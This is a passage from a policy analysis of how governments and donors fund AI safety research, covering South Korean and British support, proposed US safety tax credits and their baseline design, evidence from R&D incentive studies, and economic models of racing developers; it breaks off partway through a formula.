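The developers are contributing resources to the government. OpenAI will give the biosecurity laboratory £100 million in computing and model credits, along with access to relevant models, and Anthropic will give up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. EconoTimes notes that none of this is a cash grant. The credits probably cost the companies less than their face value, since the companies sell their models for more than it costs to run them. The laboratory may also build its methods around the donated models and find it expensive to switch later. The donations fund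 work on pathogens, so they don't add to the money for testing the donors' own products.

### Payments that reach developers

South Korea comes closest to directly subsidising compliance. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the government plans to support the "costs necessary for AI testing, certification, and impact assessments", The Asia Business Daily reports. It also plans to provide expert consulting on companies' duties and a centre to advise them on the law. Two of the Act's articles listed by the Korea Legislation Research Institute give a legal basis for such help, one on the safe use of AI and the other on special support for small and medium-sized firms. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the Act requires the government to support research and small businesses.

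The legal basis and the plan exist, but the budget, the share of each bill that the government will cover and the number of firms that have received money are unconfirmed. Support for certification may also turn out to be more guidance than money. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* describes the help with self-verification and certification as a set of national ethics principles.

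The South Korean government has begun giving AI start-ups free advice on the AI Basic Act. About 200 start-up employees attended a government briefing in Seoul on January 28, according to ZDNet Korea's *정부, 스타트업 대상 AI 기본법 설명회 개최…"혼선 최소화"* (2026), and the event included individual sessions with a centre that gives start-ups legal and accounting help. Ministries announced more briefings in March, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of SMEs and Startups to Continue AI Policy Briefings*.

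The government has also suspended fines under the Act for at least a year. A company that faces no fine has less reason to pay for an impact assessment, so a subsidy could persuade it to do one early. Once fines begin, the same subsidy would mostly save the company money on an assessment it would do anyway.

Another Korean measure helps AI suppliers without rewarding safety. From August 2026, AI products with a government certificate get easier access to public contracts, including extra points in some bids and an exemption from showing past sales in others. The certificate confirms that a product uses AI, according to NewsTomato's *AI기본법 2막…규제 넘어 K-AI 생태계 키운다* (2026). A supplier with poor safeguards would benefit as much as a careful one, unless the purchasing rules exclude it for some other reason.

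South Korea's published budgets are for using and building AI. A voucher programme will spend 62.5 billion won (about $46 million) in 2026 to help small businesses and others adopt AI, with 26 billion won reserved for 20 large projects, according to The Asia Business Daily's *"AI 도입 못 하면 뒤처진다"…정부, 625억 풀어 기업 'AX 전환' 밀어붙인다* (2026). The science ministry plans to put 4.7 trillion won ($3.49 billion) into a homegrown model, according to The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026). That money is meant for building the model, though some of it may pay for safety work on it.

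Britain pays AI companies too, mostly for products and growth. The October plan contains a £25 million challenge fund for AI and cybersecurity firms, £60 million for a fund that invests in British AI companies, and £60 million for buying research and development. The purchasing scheme covers AI security and assurance (independent checks that a system works as claimed), so a firm that sells testing tools could win a contract. It also covers health and care, and the Treasury doesn't say how much each area will get. The UK government's *£100 million competition to back British AI companies to fix public services* also offers start-ups money for work ranging from hospital waiting lists to national security.

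In DSIT's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* (2025), an industry body welcomes a British government plan to create an AI assurance profession, with a code of ethics and routes to certification. The plan could lower compliance costs without paying developers, because more qualified auditors should make audits cheaper, though training them takes time.

Other possible payments to developers remain unconfirmed. Chinese local governments may well reward companies that complete the registration of a generative AI service, and Singapore may well share the cost of testing, but the terms and amounts of both are unknown. Britain and the United States both give tax relief for research in general, and a developer might claim it for the salaries of safety researchers, but the amount that goes to safety is unconfirmed. This relief applies equally to making a model more capable and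 to looking for its dangers, so it gives a company no reason to move staff from one to the other. Proposals for a tax credit limited to safety work are meant to correct this.

### Money from developers and philanthropies

Private donors run grant programmes about as large as the smaller public ones. The AI Safety Fund has over $10 million from leading developers and philanthropies, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*. The fund's recent recipients include universities and specialist groups that test whether AI could help someone carry out a biological or cyber attack. The Foresight Institute's *Request for Proposals* offers $4.5 million to $5.5 million a year for work that includes security technology for AI. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) sets aside about $10 million, largely for policy work on how countries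 other than the United States and China can make AI safer.

Developers also let researchers use their tools for free. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers credits for its model-training service to people who study the safety of open-weight models.

| Programme | Money | Who can receive it | A main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic Safety Grants | £8.5 million planned, public | UK universities, businesses, civil society groups and public bodies | Regular meetings with the institute |
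| Challenge Fund | £5 million, public | Academic institutions and non-profits in any country | Research that would not otherwise happen |
| Alignment Project | £27 million, public and private | Academic institutions, non-profits and some companies | A final report and a free licence to the results |
| AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million, private | Outside researchers | Competitive review |
| Foresight Institute grants | $4.5–5.5 million a year, private | Individuals, non-profits and companies | Companies must explain why they need a grant |
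| Astralis Foundation grants | About $10 million, private | Researchers, writers, builders and organisers | Work on the role of middle powers |
| Thinking Machines Lab grants | Up to $50,000 each, in credits | Outside safety researchers | Work on open-weight models |

Money from developers raises a question of independence. OpenAI and Anthropic help fund the Alignment Project, and the institute that leads it also tests leading developers' models. OpenAI says its gift does not influence how the project selects research, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. But the guidance for the project's first round let each funder score applications by its own criteria, and those reviews informed the final decisions. A funder could use that right only to avoid paying for work outside its remit. Still, a public body would be in a stronger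 position to criticise a developer's model if it didn't need that developer's money for its grants.

The three British grant schemes add up to roughly £40 million since 2024, including private contributions to the Alignment Project. The institute's basic budget is £60 million for a single year, some of which may pay for the same grants. There is no confirmed public cash for frontier developers' own safety research or compliance. This pattern fits the case for subsidizing open research. It may also have a simpler explanation, which is that £450,000 matters far more to a university laboratory than to a frontier developer.

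Developers' internal budgets are probably much larger than any of this. Anthropic alone had more than $12 billion in operating expenses last year, according to CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding*. If it spent only 1 percent of that on safety, a hypothetical share, it would spend more than $120 million, at least 50 percent more than the institute's basic annual budget of about $80 million. Counting grants from American, European Union and Canadian agencies would raise the total for outside researchers, perhaps by a lot, but would show little about how a frontier developer responds when a government pays for part of its testing. South Korea could provide some evidence on smaller firms if it publishes what they spent on testing before and after receiving help.

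## How would a tax credit or grant work, and would it add safety research?

No government seems to have tried a tax credit limited to AI safety research, but two American proposals set out how one might work.

### Two American proposals

ARI published its proposal for a 25 percent credit in March 2025. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than in the previous year, publish its findings and keep a public scaling policy up to date. A scaling policy is much the same as a safety framework, and ARI wants it to cover risk assessment, security, incident response and human oversight, among other things. The Treasury and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) would run the credit, which would end after ten years unless Congress renewed it.

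Research in eight fields would qualify: governance, security against attacks and theft, safety in the narrow sense of robustness and fail-safes, alignment, bias and fairness, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. The list goes far beyond catastrophic risk. For example, a developer that studied how office workers prefer to correct a chatbot's drafts could plausibly classify the work as human-AI collaboration.

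The scaling-policy condition would change little at the largest companies. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, ARI's longer explanation of the plan, names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as developers that already had a scaling policy. California's SB 53 has since made safety frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers. The publication rule is more demanding, and it would let outsiders see what the public money had paid for.

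Haykel's worked example shows how much a tax credit's value depends on its drafting. An invented developer called Matrix earns $1 billion before tax and spends $40 million on qualifying research. Haykel takes 25 percent of the $40 million and makes the resulting $10 million of income tax-exempt. This is a deduction, which at the federal rate of 21 percent saves Matrix $2.1 million, or about 5 cents for each dollar of research. A credit would save the full $10 million. Haykel also applies the 25 percent to all $40 million, although ARI's stated aim is to reward new spending. If Matrix had spent $30 million the year before and the credit covered only the increase, it would get $2.5 million. ARI's memo is consistent with a credit on all qualifying spending or only on the increase.

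ARI wanted Congress to put the credit into the large tax bill of 2025. Axios reported that ARI would press Republicans, who had almost no appetite for new rules on AI companies. Supporters argue that tax credits are easier to pass than rules, which may be true. The fight over AI in that bill was about a pause on state AI laws, which the Senate struck out by 99 votes to 1, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). Washington Examiner's *State-level AI regulation ban left out of Trump agenda law* reports that the bill became law without the pause. The law apparently left out ARI's credit too, and as of December 2026 no later bill seems to contain it. Some bills do offer tax credits connected with AI, but for staff training. American Action Forum lists one with a 50 percent credit for cybersecurity training.

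Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a larger scheme in a 2026 article. They write that developers invest tens to hundreds of times more in making AI powerful than in making it safe. Their plan would give developers a credit for safety research and customers a credit for buying AI products that meet a safety standard. It would also take tax benefits back from unsafe developers to fund public safety work. According to Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed an earlier draft, the research credit would cover alignment research, interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), tests against attackers, and training staff in secure design. The draft also contained tax surcharges for preventable risks, such as a system that foreseeably damages critical infrastructure.

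The consumer credit could be the strongest incentive in the scheme. In Arbel's example, a business choosing between two AI providers gets a 10 percent tax credit on each token (the small unit of text by which providers charge) it buys from the certified one. A customer that spends $1 million a year would save $100,000. If every customer of a company with Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion qualified, the credit would be worth about $1.7 billion a quarter, so the company would work hard to keep its certificate. Foreign developers that sell to Americans would have the same incentive. Arbel points out that Korean appliance makers and Chinese solar-panel producers redesigned their products to qualify for American energy-efficiency credits. But the credit is a certified subsidy, which depends on an outside auditor's finding, and Arbel concedes that comprehensive criteria may not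 exist yet.

Taking benefits back is a weaker tool. A developer that had received $35 million in credits and then released a model that caused serious harm could lose the $35 million, which is trivial for a company holding more than $100 billion. A developer that never claimed the credit would lose nothing. The threat of losing credits might also give companies a reason to play down their own incidents. The surcharges in the earlier draft could be much larger, because their size need not depend on past claims.

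Arbel uses the term "catalytic regulation" for steering companies towards safety with rewards rather than mandates and penalties. Besides tax credits, the rewards include priority in government purchasing, faster security clearances and a presidential medal for perhaps three organisations a year. Arbel argues that such rewards would give more influence to the people in each company who already care about safety. They could also lead to the tests and methods that a later law would need. His evidence that prestige improves safety is thin, though. Workplaces in a voluntary federal safety programme have injury rates about 50 percent below their industries' averages, but safe workplaces are also the most likely to join.

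Arbel's main precedent for the research credit is the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which subsidised research on rare diseases. Hundreds of drugs won approval in the following decades. Drug companies had plenty of money before the Act, so Arbel concludes that the credit changed how they spent additional money, and he wants the same effect at AI developers. However, the Act also gave companies seven years of exclusive sales, so not all of those drugs can be attributed to the credit. Success is also harder to judge in alignment research, because nobody certifies that a method works as regulators do when they approve a drug.

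### The baseline

Suppose a developer's safety spending rises from $100 million to $140 million. A 25 percent credit on all of it pays $35 million, while a 25 percent credit on the increase alone pays $10 million. If the developer would have spent $130 million without the credit, the credit adds $10 million of research. The public then pays $3.50 for each added dollar if the credit covers all spending, and $1 if it covers only the increase.

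Last year's spending is a poor baseline for a credit that pays only for increases, because this year's spending becomes the baseline for next year. With a 25 percent credit, an extra dollar of spending earns 25 cents now but raises next year's baseline by a dollar, which can reduce next year's credit by 25 cents. At 5 percent interest, losing 25 cents a year from now is like losing 23.8 cents today, so the developer gains about 1 cent. The subsidy is no larger for a lasting increase. A developer that spends an extra dollar every year from now on gets 25 cents once, which is about 1 percent of the $21 the commitment costs in today's money.

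The developer avoids the loss if it was going to spend less next year anyway, so this baseline rewards uneven spending. Suppose a developer spent $100 million last year. If it spends $120 million in each of the next four years, it gets a $5 million credit in the first year and nothing afterwards. If it alternates between $140 million and $100 million, it spends the same $480 million but gets $20 million in credits. A research team that grows and shrinks every year would probably do worse work. The credit is also planned to end after ten years, and spending in the tenth year would not raise a future baseline, so developers would have a reason to save projects for that year.

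Growth causes the opposite problem. A developer that already planned to increase its safety budget by 40 percent a year, in line with the rest of the company, would spend $140 million, $196 million and $274 million over three years. It would collect about $44 million for following that plan. In an industry that grows this fast, most developers would exceed the previous year's spending without changing their plans.

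Haykel's version of the ARI credit avoids the 1-cent problem, but at a high cost to the government. A developer that spends more than it did last year receives credit on all of its spending, not just the increase. If it spent $100 million last year, spending the same amount again would earn nothing, while spending one dollar more would earn $25 million. Each further dollar earns 25 cents, and spending more now doesn't reduce later credits for a developer that expects to exceed next year's threshold easily. In the example, the government pays $35 million, most of it for research that the developer was already doing.

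A fixed baseline keeps the full 25-cent incentive at a lower cost. If Congress set each developer's baseline at its average spending over, say, the three years before the law, an extra dollar spent in any later year would earn 25 cents without raising future baselines. But the baseline would go out of date. A developer with a $100 million baseline that grew to spend $500 million a year on safety research would collect $100 million a year, even if it would have grown as much without the subsidy. A new company has no past spending to average, so it would need a different kind of baseline.

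Congress could instead set the baseline as a share of the developer's total research spending. If the share were 5 percent, a company that spent $2 billion on research would earn the credit only on safety spending above $100 million, and if its total research spending doubled, so would the baseline. This would reward a developer for changing its priorities, which is Arbel's goal, and not for growth alone. But a company could inflate its credit by overstating its safety spending or understating its total research spending.

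Competitive grants need no baseline, because officials choose which projects to fund. A House bill of December 2025 would have the National Academy of Sciences, an independent scientific body, set up such a programme for safe AI models and research. LegiScan's *Legislative Research* lists it as referred to the House science committee on December 3. Officials can reject a project that a company would obviously do without a grant, but they have to guess at the company's plans and can spend only what Congress gives them.

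| Design | Payment when spending rises from $100 million to $140 million | Value of an extra dollar to the developer | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of all spending | $35 million | 25 cents | Pays mostly for existing work |
| 25% of the increase over last year | $10 million | About 1 cent | Rewards uneven spending and ordinary growth |
| 25% of all spending, if above last year's | $35 million | 25 cents for a developer that keeps growing | Pays for existing work and punishes a flat year |
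| 25% of spending above a fixed $100 million | $10 million | 25 cents | The baseline goes out of date |
| Competitive grant | The size of the grant | Depends on the project | Officials must judge what would happen without it |

### Evidence from other industries

Britain gives companies extra tax relief for research, with a better rate for small and medium-sized firms. In 2008 it raised the asset limit for the better rate from €43 million to €86 million. Dechezleprêtre, Einiö and colleagues (2022), in *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?*, compared firms just under the new limit with firms just over it, a method called regression discontinuity. They found no significant differences before the reform, so a gap that opened afterwards is probably the effect of the tax relief. Between 2009 and 2011, the firms just under the limit spent £63,387 a year more on research than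 those just over it, compared with an average of £73,977 before the reform. They also filed more patents, by about three-quarters of the earlier average. The extra patents were as good as the old ones by several measures, which suggests that the firms did real research rather than just relabelling other spending as research.

The reform cut the cost of research for these firms by about a fifth. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimate that when research becomes 1 percent cheaper, firms do about 4 percent more of it. Most studies find an increase of 1 to 2 percent, and an earlier version of the paper, *Do Tax Incentives for Research Increase Firm Innovation?* (2016), put it at 2.6 percent. These firms probably responded more strongly because many of them were short of money. The effect was significant only in industries where firms hold little cash, and it came mainly from firms that already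 did research.

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues warn against applying the result to firms of every size. They estimate that each pound of tax relief leads to £1.90 of extra research at large companies, against £2.90 to £3.90 at smaller firms. But the large-company figure assumes a response of 1.4 percent, the lowest that the data on smaller firms support, and nobody observed that response in large companies. The study also can't settle the choice of baseline, because the British relief covers all of a firm's research.

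Cash grants had large effects on small firms too. In 2013, the US Department of Energy gave them up to $150,000 to test an idea and then up to $1 million to develop it. Officials rank the applicants in each competition without knowing how many will win. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) used the rankings of over 4,500 firms that applied between 1995 and 2013 to compare those just above the cutoff with those just below it. The smaller grant raised a firm's later patents, weighted by how often other patents cited them, by about 250 percent. It also raised employment by 19 percent and wages by 11 percent.

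The gains were larger at young firms, and the effect on patents fell by 20 percent with each previous award a firm had won. The million-dollar grants doubled patents, so they achieved far less per dollar, and they had no detectable effect on staff or wages. The estimate that patents doubled may be too high, because there were too few applicants for the same careful comparison, and the winners may have been better firms from the start.

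In NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, Howell reports that the grants seem to displace private investment at larger firms that win many of them. A frontier developer is more like these firms than like a start-up testing its first idea. Howell also describes a US Air Force experiment that ran competitions on narrow topics, such as a replacement for silver paint on aircraft, alongside an open one where firms could propose anything they thought useful. Winning the open competition led to more patents, venture capital and military use of the technology, while winning a narrow one had no measurable effect. A grant programme for AI safety might therefore do better to describe the danger and let applicants choose the method.

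A grant can also benefit firms that don't receive it. *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D* estimates that for every patent from a firm with an energy grant, others produced three more. Such a grant could be worth paying even if the recipient would have done some of the work anyway. Safety research that a developer keeps to itself can't benefit other firms in this way.

A tax incentive can lead firms to relabel other spending as research. In China, a firm got a large tax cut once its research spending passed a certain share of its sales, which depended on the firm's size. Using tax records and an economic model, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* that 24.2 percent of the research firms reported was relabelled spending. Some of it was ordinary administration, according to Chen and colleagues' 2017 summary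 of their work. Firms also did more real research, and doubling real research raises a firm's productivity by an estimated 9 percent.

In simulations by Chen and colleagues, an all-or-nothing threshold works better than an ordinary credit when relabelling is common. One likely reason is that a firm past the threshold gains nothing by relabelling more, while under an ordinary credit a firm gains from every dollar it relabels. Haykel's version of the ARI credit has a threshold but pays 25 cents on each dollar above it, so firms would still gain by relabelling more.

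In most of this research, smaller firms respond more to subsidies. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues found this pattern and cite studies from the United States, Spain, Israel, Italy and Ireland that found it too. A small firm often has good projects that no bank will finance, so a subsidy lets it start one. A frontier developer that leaves a safety project undone usually has the money but has decided to spend it on something else.

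A tax credit can also have little effect when the possible profit is very large. Most American states give a tax credit to angel investors, who put their own money into start-ups. Howell and colleagues found that these credits raised the number of angel investments by about 18 percent but did not increase the number of high-tech firms or jobs. Some of the investments were relabeled stakes that insiders or relatives would have taken anyway. Professional investors looking for a huge success barely responded, and one explained, "I'm more focused on the big win than offsetting a loss." The head of a frontier developer might respond similarly to a 25 percent credit on safety research.

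Suppose a developer spends $100 million on safety research, and a credit on all its safety spending makes that research 25 percent cheaper. The developer would raise its spending to about $150 million if its response were 1.4, the figure Dechezleprêtre and colleagues assume for large companies. The credit would cost $37.5 million, or 75 cents for each added dollar. If the response were only 0.2, an invented figure for a company that cares much more about speed than cost, spending would rise to about $106 million, and the public would pay roughly $26 million for $6 million of extra research.

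The developer's response matters much less under a previous-year baseline, because the credit makes an extra dollar of research only about 1 percent cheaper. Even a response as strong as the British firms' would add about $5 million of research.

### What counts as safety research?

Safety research is harder to define than research on rare diseases, because some of it also makes an AI model a better product. According to Arbel, studies have found that scores on many safety tests rise with a model's general capability. A developer could therefore build a more capable model and use its higher safety scores to claim the credit for part of the cost.

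Computing costs are particularly hard to divide. One training run can teach a model both to write better software and to refuse to write malicious software, and a tax inspector has no obvious way to split the bill. Computing is already a problem for the ordinary American research credit, and a safety credit would need even finer distinctions. OpenAI asked the Treasury in June 2026 to update one of the ordinary credit's computer-related rules, and Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI's Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* (2026) calls the existing framework antiquated.

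The ordinary research credit also affects how much a safety credit could change a developer's priorities. AI engineers' wages and cloud computing may qualify for the ordinary credit at 20 percent, according to Compute Law Blog. A dollar of safety research would have a 25-cent advantage over a dollar of other research if it could earn both credits, but perhaps only a 5-cent advantage if it could earn just one. Congress would have to specify in the law whether developers could claim both. In *United Therapeutics Corporation* (2023), a U.S. Tax Court case, a drug company had claimed both the research credit and the orphan drug credit over four years, and some of its expenses qualified for both.

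Suppose a developer's reported safety spending rises from $100 million, all of it real research, to $140 million, with the same share of relabelling as in China. Its real safety research would then be about $106 million, so a credit on the increase would pay $10 million for about $6 million of added work. The share could be lower in AI, since ARI's publication rule would expose a company that claimed for research it never did. It could also be higher, because developers do so much work that serves both purposes.

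Arbel accepts that this is the most serious objection to a research subsidy. He replies that developers already have all the incentive they need to improve capability, so it would make no sense for them to risk their reputations on elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy. This is a good answer to the concern that companies would move money from safety to capability, but they can also relabel work without changing any of it. Their accountants only need to describe an existing project in different words, as companies' accountants in China did with office expenses.

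Narotzki reports Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's argument that waiting for perfect measures of safety would leave the advantage with capability research, which already gets most of the money. They would begin with broad categories of spending that an inspector can verify, refine them as the field matures, and require outside attestation and audits. Narotzki notes the remaining difficulties: tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims about AI, companies would lobby for weaker standards, and developers could move abroad to avoid penalties.

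It might be better to begin with a narrow list of eligible activities. Testing by an outside company, computing time that a developer gives to independent researchers and published studies of deceptive behaviour are all hard to confuse with product development. ARI's categories of data privacy and human-AI collaboration could much more easily be stretched to include it. A narrow list would leave out some valuable work inside companies, such as better security for model weights, but the public would know more about what it was paying for.

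### Are there enough researchers?

A credit can raise spending on safety without adding any safety work. Suppose developers together employ 100 safety researchers at $1 million each, and nobody else can do the job. A credit encourages every developer to hire more, so they bid up the pay of the same 100 people to $1.4 million each, and safety spending rises from $100 million to $140 million. A 25% credit on the increase pays developers $10 million, although the amount of research hasn't changed. An auditor would not find other work relabelled as safety, because the developers did spend the money on safety researchers.

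It is not known how closely the real labour market resembles this example. Arbel says that top AI talent is scarce and that companies already compete ferociously for it, but he gives no figures. In Howell's study, the small energy grants increased payroll mostly by adding staff rather than by raising wages. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues recognise that higher wages could absorb some of a tax subsidy in the short run. They think this is a minor problem in Britain, because inventors can move there from other countries and patents rose along with spending.

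Neither study rules out the problem for AI. Both compare subsidised firms with similar firms that didn't get the subsidy. A few hundred small companies can hire from a large labour market without raising wages much, but a credit for frontier developers would go to nearly all the main employers of safety researchers at once. If it raised pay across the whole field, comparing two developers wouldn't reveal the increase.

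Such shortages should ease with time, since higher pay attracts people from other fields and gives students a reason to train. ARI's ten-year term is therefore more useful than a credit that Congress might cancel after two years. Subsidies for computing time would raise salaries less, although chips can also be scarce.

The shortage may also be less severe outside the large companies, since Britain's Alignment Project turned away most of the researchers who applied to it. A grant to a university can pay for these researchers directly. A tax credit would support them only if a developer hired them, and a developer that hired them away from a university would report more safety spending even if they continued the same research.

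## Would more safety spending make competition between developers less dangerous?

A tax credit or grant that adds real safety research can still fail to make AI safer, because developers may respond by building more capable models sooner. Nobody seems to have studied how competing frontier developers respond to a safety subsidy, so the evidence comes from formal models and one online experiment.

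### Cheaper computing for everyone

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model developers that race to build a new AI system. Each developer buys computing power and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance, p, is

p = B × Xp^β

where Xp is the compute it spends on performance, B is its skill at using that compute, and β measures how fast performance grows with compute. If β is 0.5, a developer needs four times the compute to double its performance. Its safety, s, is

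s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

where Xs is the compute it spends on safety, and A and α do the same jobs as B and β. The last term contains θ, the safety-performance trade-off, which is the degree to which making a model more capable makes it costlier to keep safe. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on safety. If θ is zero, performance has no effect on safety.

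The number s is the odds against a given developer causing a disaster. An s of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90 percent chance that the developer does not cause one. In the main version of the model, any developer can cause a disaster, and σ is the chance that none does.

A developer's chance of winning, q, is its share of total performance, so a developer with twice its only rival's performance wins two times out of three. The winner gets a prize worth 1 if there is no disaster. A disaster wipes out the prize and costs each developer d. With compute at price r, each developer chooses Xs and Xp to maximise

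σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

If a subsidy makes compute cheaper for everyone, developers can buy more for both purposes. The effect on safety becomes clear when the formula for p replaces p in the formula for s:

s = (A / B^θ) × Xs^α × Xp^(−θβ)

A developer that multiplies both kinds of spending by c multiplies its safety by c^(α − θβ). If θ is greater than α/β, the exponent is negative and more compute makes the developer less safe.

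With α and β both at 0.5, the dividing line is θ = 1. A developer with an s of 9 has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a disaster. If it doubles both kinds of spending and θ is 2, the exponent is −0.5, s falls to 6.4, and the chance drops to 86 percent. If θ is 0.5, the exponent is 0.25, s rises to 10.7, and the chance rises to about 91 percent. Developers also change the split between safety and performance when the price changes, but this did not reverse the result in the cases with identical developers that Jensen and colleagues solved.

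A government that gave out free time on public chips without conditions would therefore be taking a risk, because developers would be safer with more expensive chips if θ is high.

The equations are too complicated to solve exactly, so Jensen and colleagues had a computer adjust each developer's choice to its rival's until neither would gain by changing. They repeated this for many parameter values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tried. Their results are therefore numerical regularities that they have not proved. The model also does not let developers enter or leave the race.

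### Cheaper computing for one developer

A government could also subsidise a single developer. In the model, it can bring the chance of disaster as close to zero as it likes by making that developer's compute cheap enough. Rivals can then no longer compete, so the favoured developer can spend on safety instead of chasing performance. But unless the trade-off between safety and performance is weak, a small subsidy reduces safety, which recovers only when the developer's compute price falls much further.

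This result assumes that a developer wants performance only to win. If a better model also earns more money even when there is no rival, which seems likely, the favoured developer still has a reason to keep improving performance. The policy would also be very expensive, given what frontier developers pay for compute.

Whether a moderate subsidy improves safety depends partly on which developer gets it. In one set of examples, one developer is twice as good as its rival at turning compute into performance, and the subsidy halves the price of compute for whoever receives it. When the trade-off is moderately strong, it is safer to subsidise the stronger developer, because its lead grows and it can be careful under less pressure. Subsidising the weaker one narrows the gap, and both cut corners. When the trade-off is very strong, giving no subsidy is safer than giving any of the moderate ones.

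When the trade-off is weak, which developer it is safer to help depends on whose system can cause a disaster. If either developer's system can, it may be safer to help the weaker developer, because a larger gap would push that developer to neglect safety. If only the winner's system can, helping the stronger developer is safer unless θ is below −1, meaning that performance itself makes a model much safer. General help with computing costs could therefore make a disaster more likely if a government gave it to smaller developers so they could catch up.

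Jensen and colleagues find that subsidising the more cautious developer, meaning the one that believes safety is hard to achieve, is often the wrong choice. If the two developers' beliefs differ only somewhat, subsidising the overconfident rival can be safer. The subsidy should go to the cautious developer if its rival thinks safety is trivially easy and only the winner of the competition can cause a disaster.

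The model can also define caution as fear of a disaster's cost. For many parameter values, it is then safer to subsidise the less worried developer. A worried developer won't give up much safety when it falls behind, whereas a less worried one cuts corners under pressure and relaxes when ahead. These results apply to developers that value safety because a disaster would cost them money. A developer that cared only about safety would behave differently.

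### Payments that depend on the result

Governments can attach conditions to the money. *Roles for third parties in promoting safe AI innovation*, a summary of follow-up work by the same team, compares a discount on inputs to safety research, a certified subsidy, and a penalty for developers that miss a safety threshold. All three generally do better than cheap compute that developers can use as they like. Certified subsidies and penalties can be much more effective than the discount, in both cost and added safety.

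In the 2023 model, a developer collects its prize only if there is no disaster, so better safety makes each gain in performance worth more. A discount on safety research therefore encourages developers to spend more on performance too, so it might reduce the danger less than expected.

Under a certified subsidy, an auditor examines a developer's spending plans. If the plans meet the safety threshold, the developer gets a subsidy on everything it spends, including its work on performance. Unlike a payment to the safest developer, this subsidy depends on how safe the developer will be after receiving it, so the developer can't take the money and then become careless. Its rivals can qualify too, so they have less reason to respond recklessly.

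A hypothetical race between two developers shows the difference. The table gives one developer's expected profit in millions of dollars, and the rival faces the same choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Developer is careful | 10 | 2 |
| Developer cuts corners | 14 | 6 |

Each developer earns $4 million more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does. Both therefore cut corners and earn $6 million each, although each would earn $10 million if both were careful.

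An unconditional payment of $5 million raises all four numbers and changes nobody's choice. A certified subsidy of $5 million raises only the top row, to 15 and 7, so being careful now pays better in both columns. A penalty of $5 million lowers the bottom row to 9 and 1 and has the same effect.

The subsidy costs the public $10 million for the two developers. The penalty costs nothing beyond enforcement, and neither developer has to pay it because both are careful. With the threat of a penalty, each earns $10 million instead of $6 million. According to the summary, real developers might even prefer severe penalties if these stopped their competitors from cutting corners.

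If the payment were $3 million instead of $5 million, neither developer would change its behaviour. A certified subsidy that is slightly too small adds no safety, but it also costs nothing because nobody claims it.

Penalties look worse when the government can't regulate one of the developers. If a foreign rival cuts corners, a careful developer at home earns $2 million under the penalty and $7 million under the subsidy. It stays careful in both cases, but the penalty leaves it with less than the $6 million it earned before the policy. This is the strongest argument in the example for subsidies over penalties.

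In *Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (2020), Han, Pereira and colleagues compare rewards and punishments in a different model of a race. They find that rewarding developers for following safety measures may, in several scenarios, speed up development while keeping it safe. Jensen and colleagues summarize this work as showing that both policies reduce risk under certain conditions, but that only punishments can lead to over-regulation and too little innovation.

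In some short races between developers, punishing every unsafe choice makes society worse off because it also suppresses beneficial innovation. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes letting developers commit to safe procedures and signal this to their rivals. *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) adds that early in a technology's life there is usually little data on its risks, so neither simple punishments nor simple rewards can fully solve the problem.

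### Faster racing

Han and colleagues treat faster development as a benefit of rewards, but in Gan's model of three racing developers, it is dangerous in itself. Developers in Gan's model speed up, which cancels some of the gain from safety research.

The model covers the period between AI that can automate the engineering of AI models and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At the start, each developer uses 50 percent of its compute for research on more capable models, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent to serve customers. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of a catastrophe, such as people losing control of AI. These inputs are illustrative. The 18 months and the 75 percent come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan assumed the safety share.

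Gan then imposes higher safety shares on all three developers and compares the race with a common limit on research speed.

| Safety share | Capability research in the race | Catastrophe risk in the race | Catastrophe risk under a common limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 75% | 5.8% |
| 10% | 58.9% | 67.5% | 5.0% |
| 25% | 75% | 53.6% | 4.1% |

Five times as much safety research cuts the risk by about 21 percentage points, and would cut it further if developers kept to their original speed. Interpolating from Gan's results for more productive safety research gives a risk of about 46 percent with a 25 percent safety share and an unchanged 50 percent research share. Faster racing therefore cancels roughly a quarter of the potential reduction in risk. When Gan makes safety research more productive instead of more plentiful, racing cancels 26 to 34 percent of the reduction.

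Developers speed up because of how they weigh delay. Waiting gives safety research more time, and this usually lowers the total danger, which Gan measures by adding up the monthly hazard over the whole period. A racing developer accepts another month of delay only if it lowers that total by at least 0.083. This hurdle is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π = 3 × 0.0025 + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 ≈ 0.083

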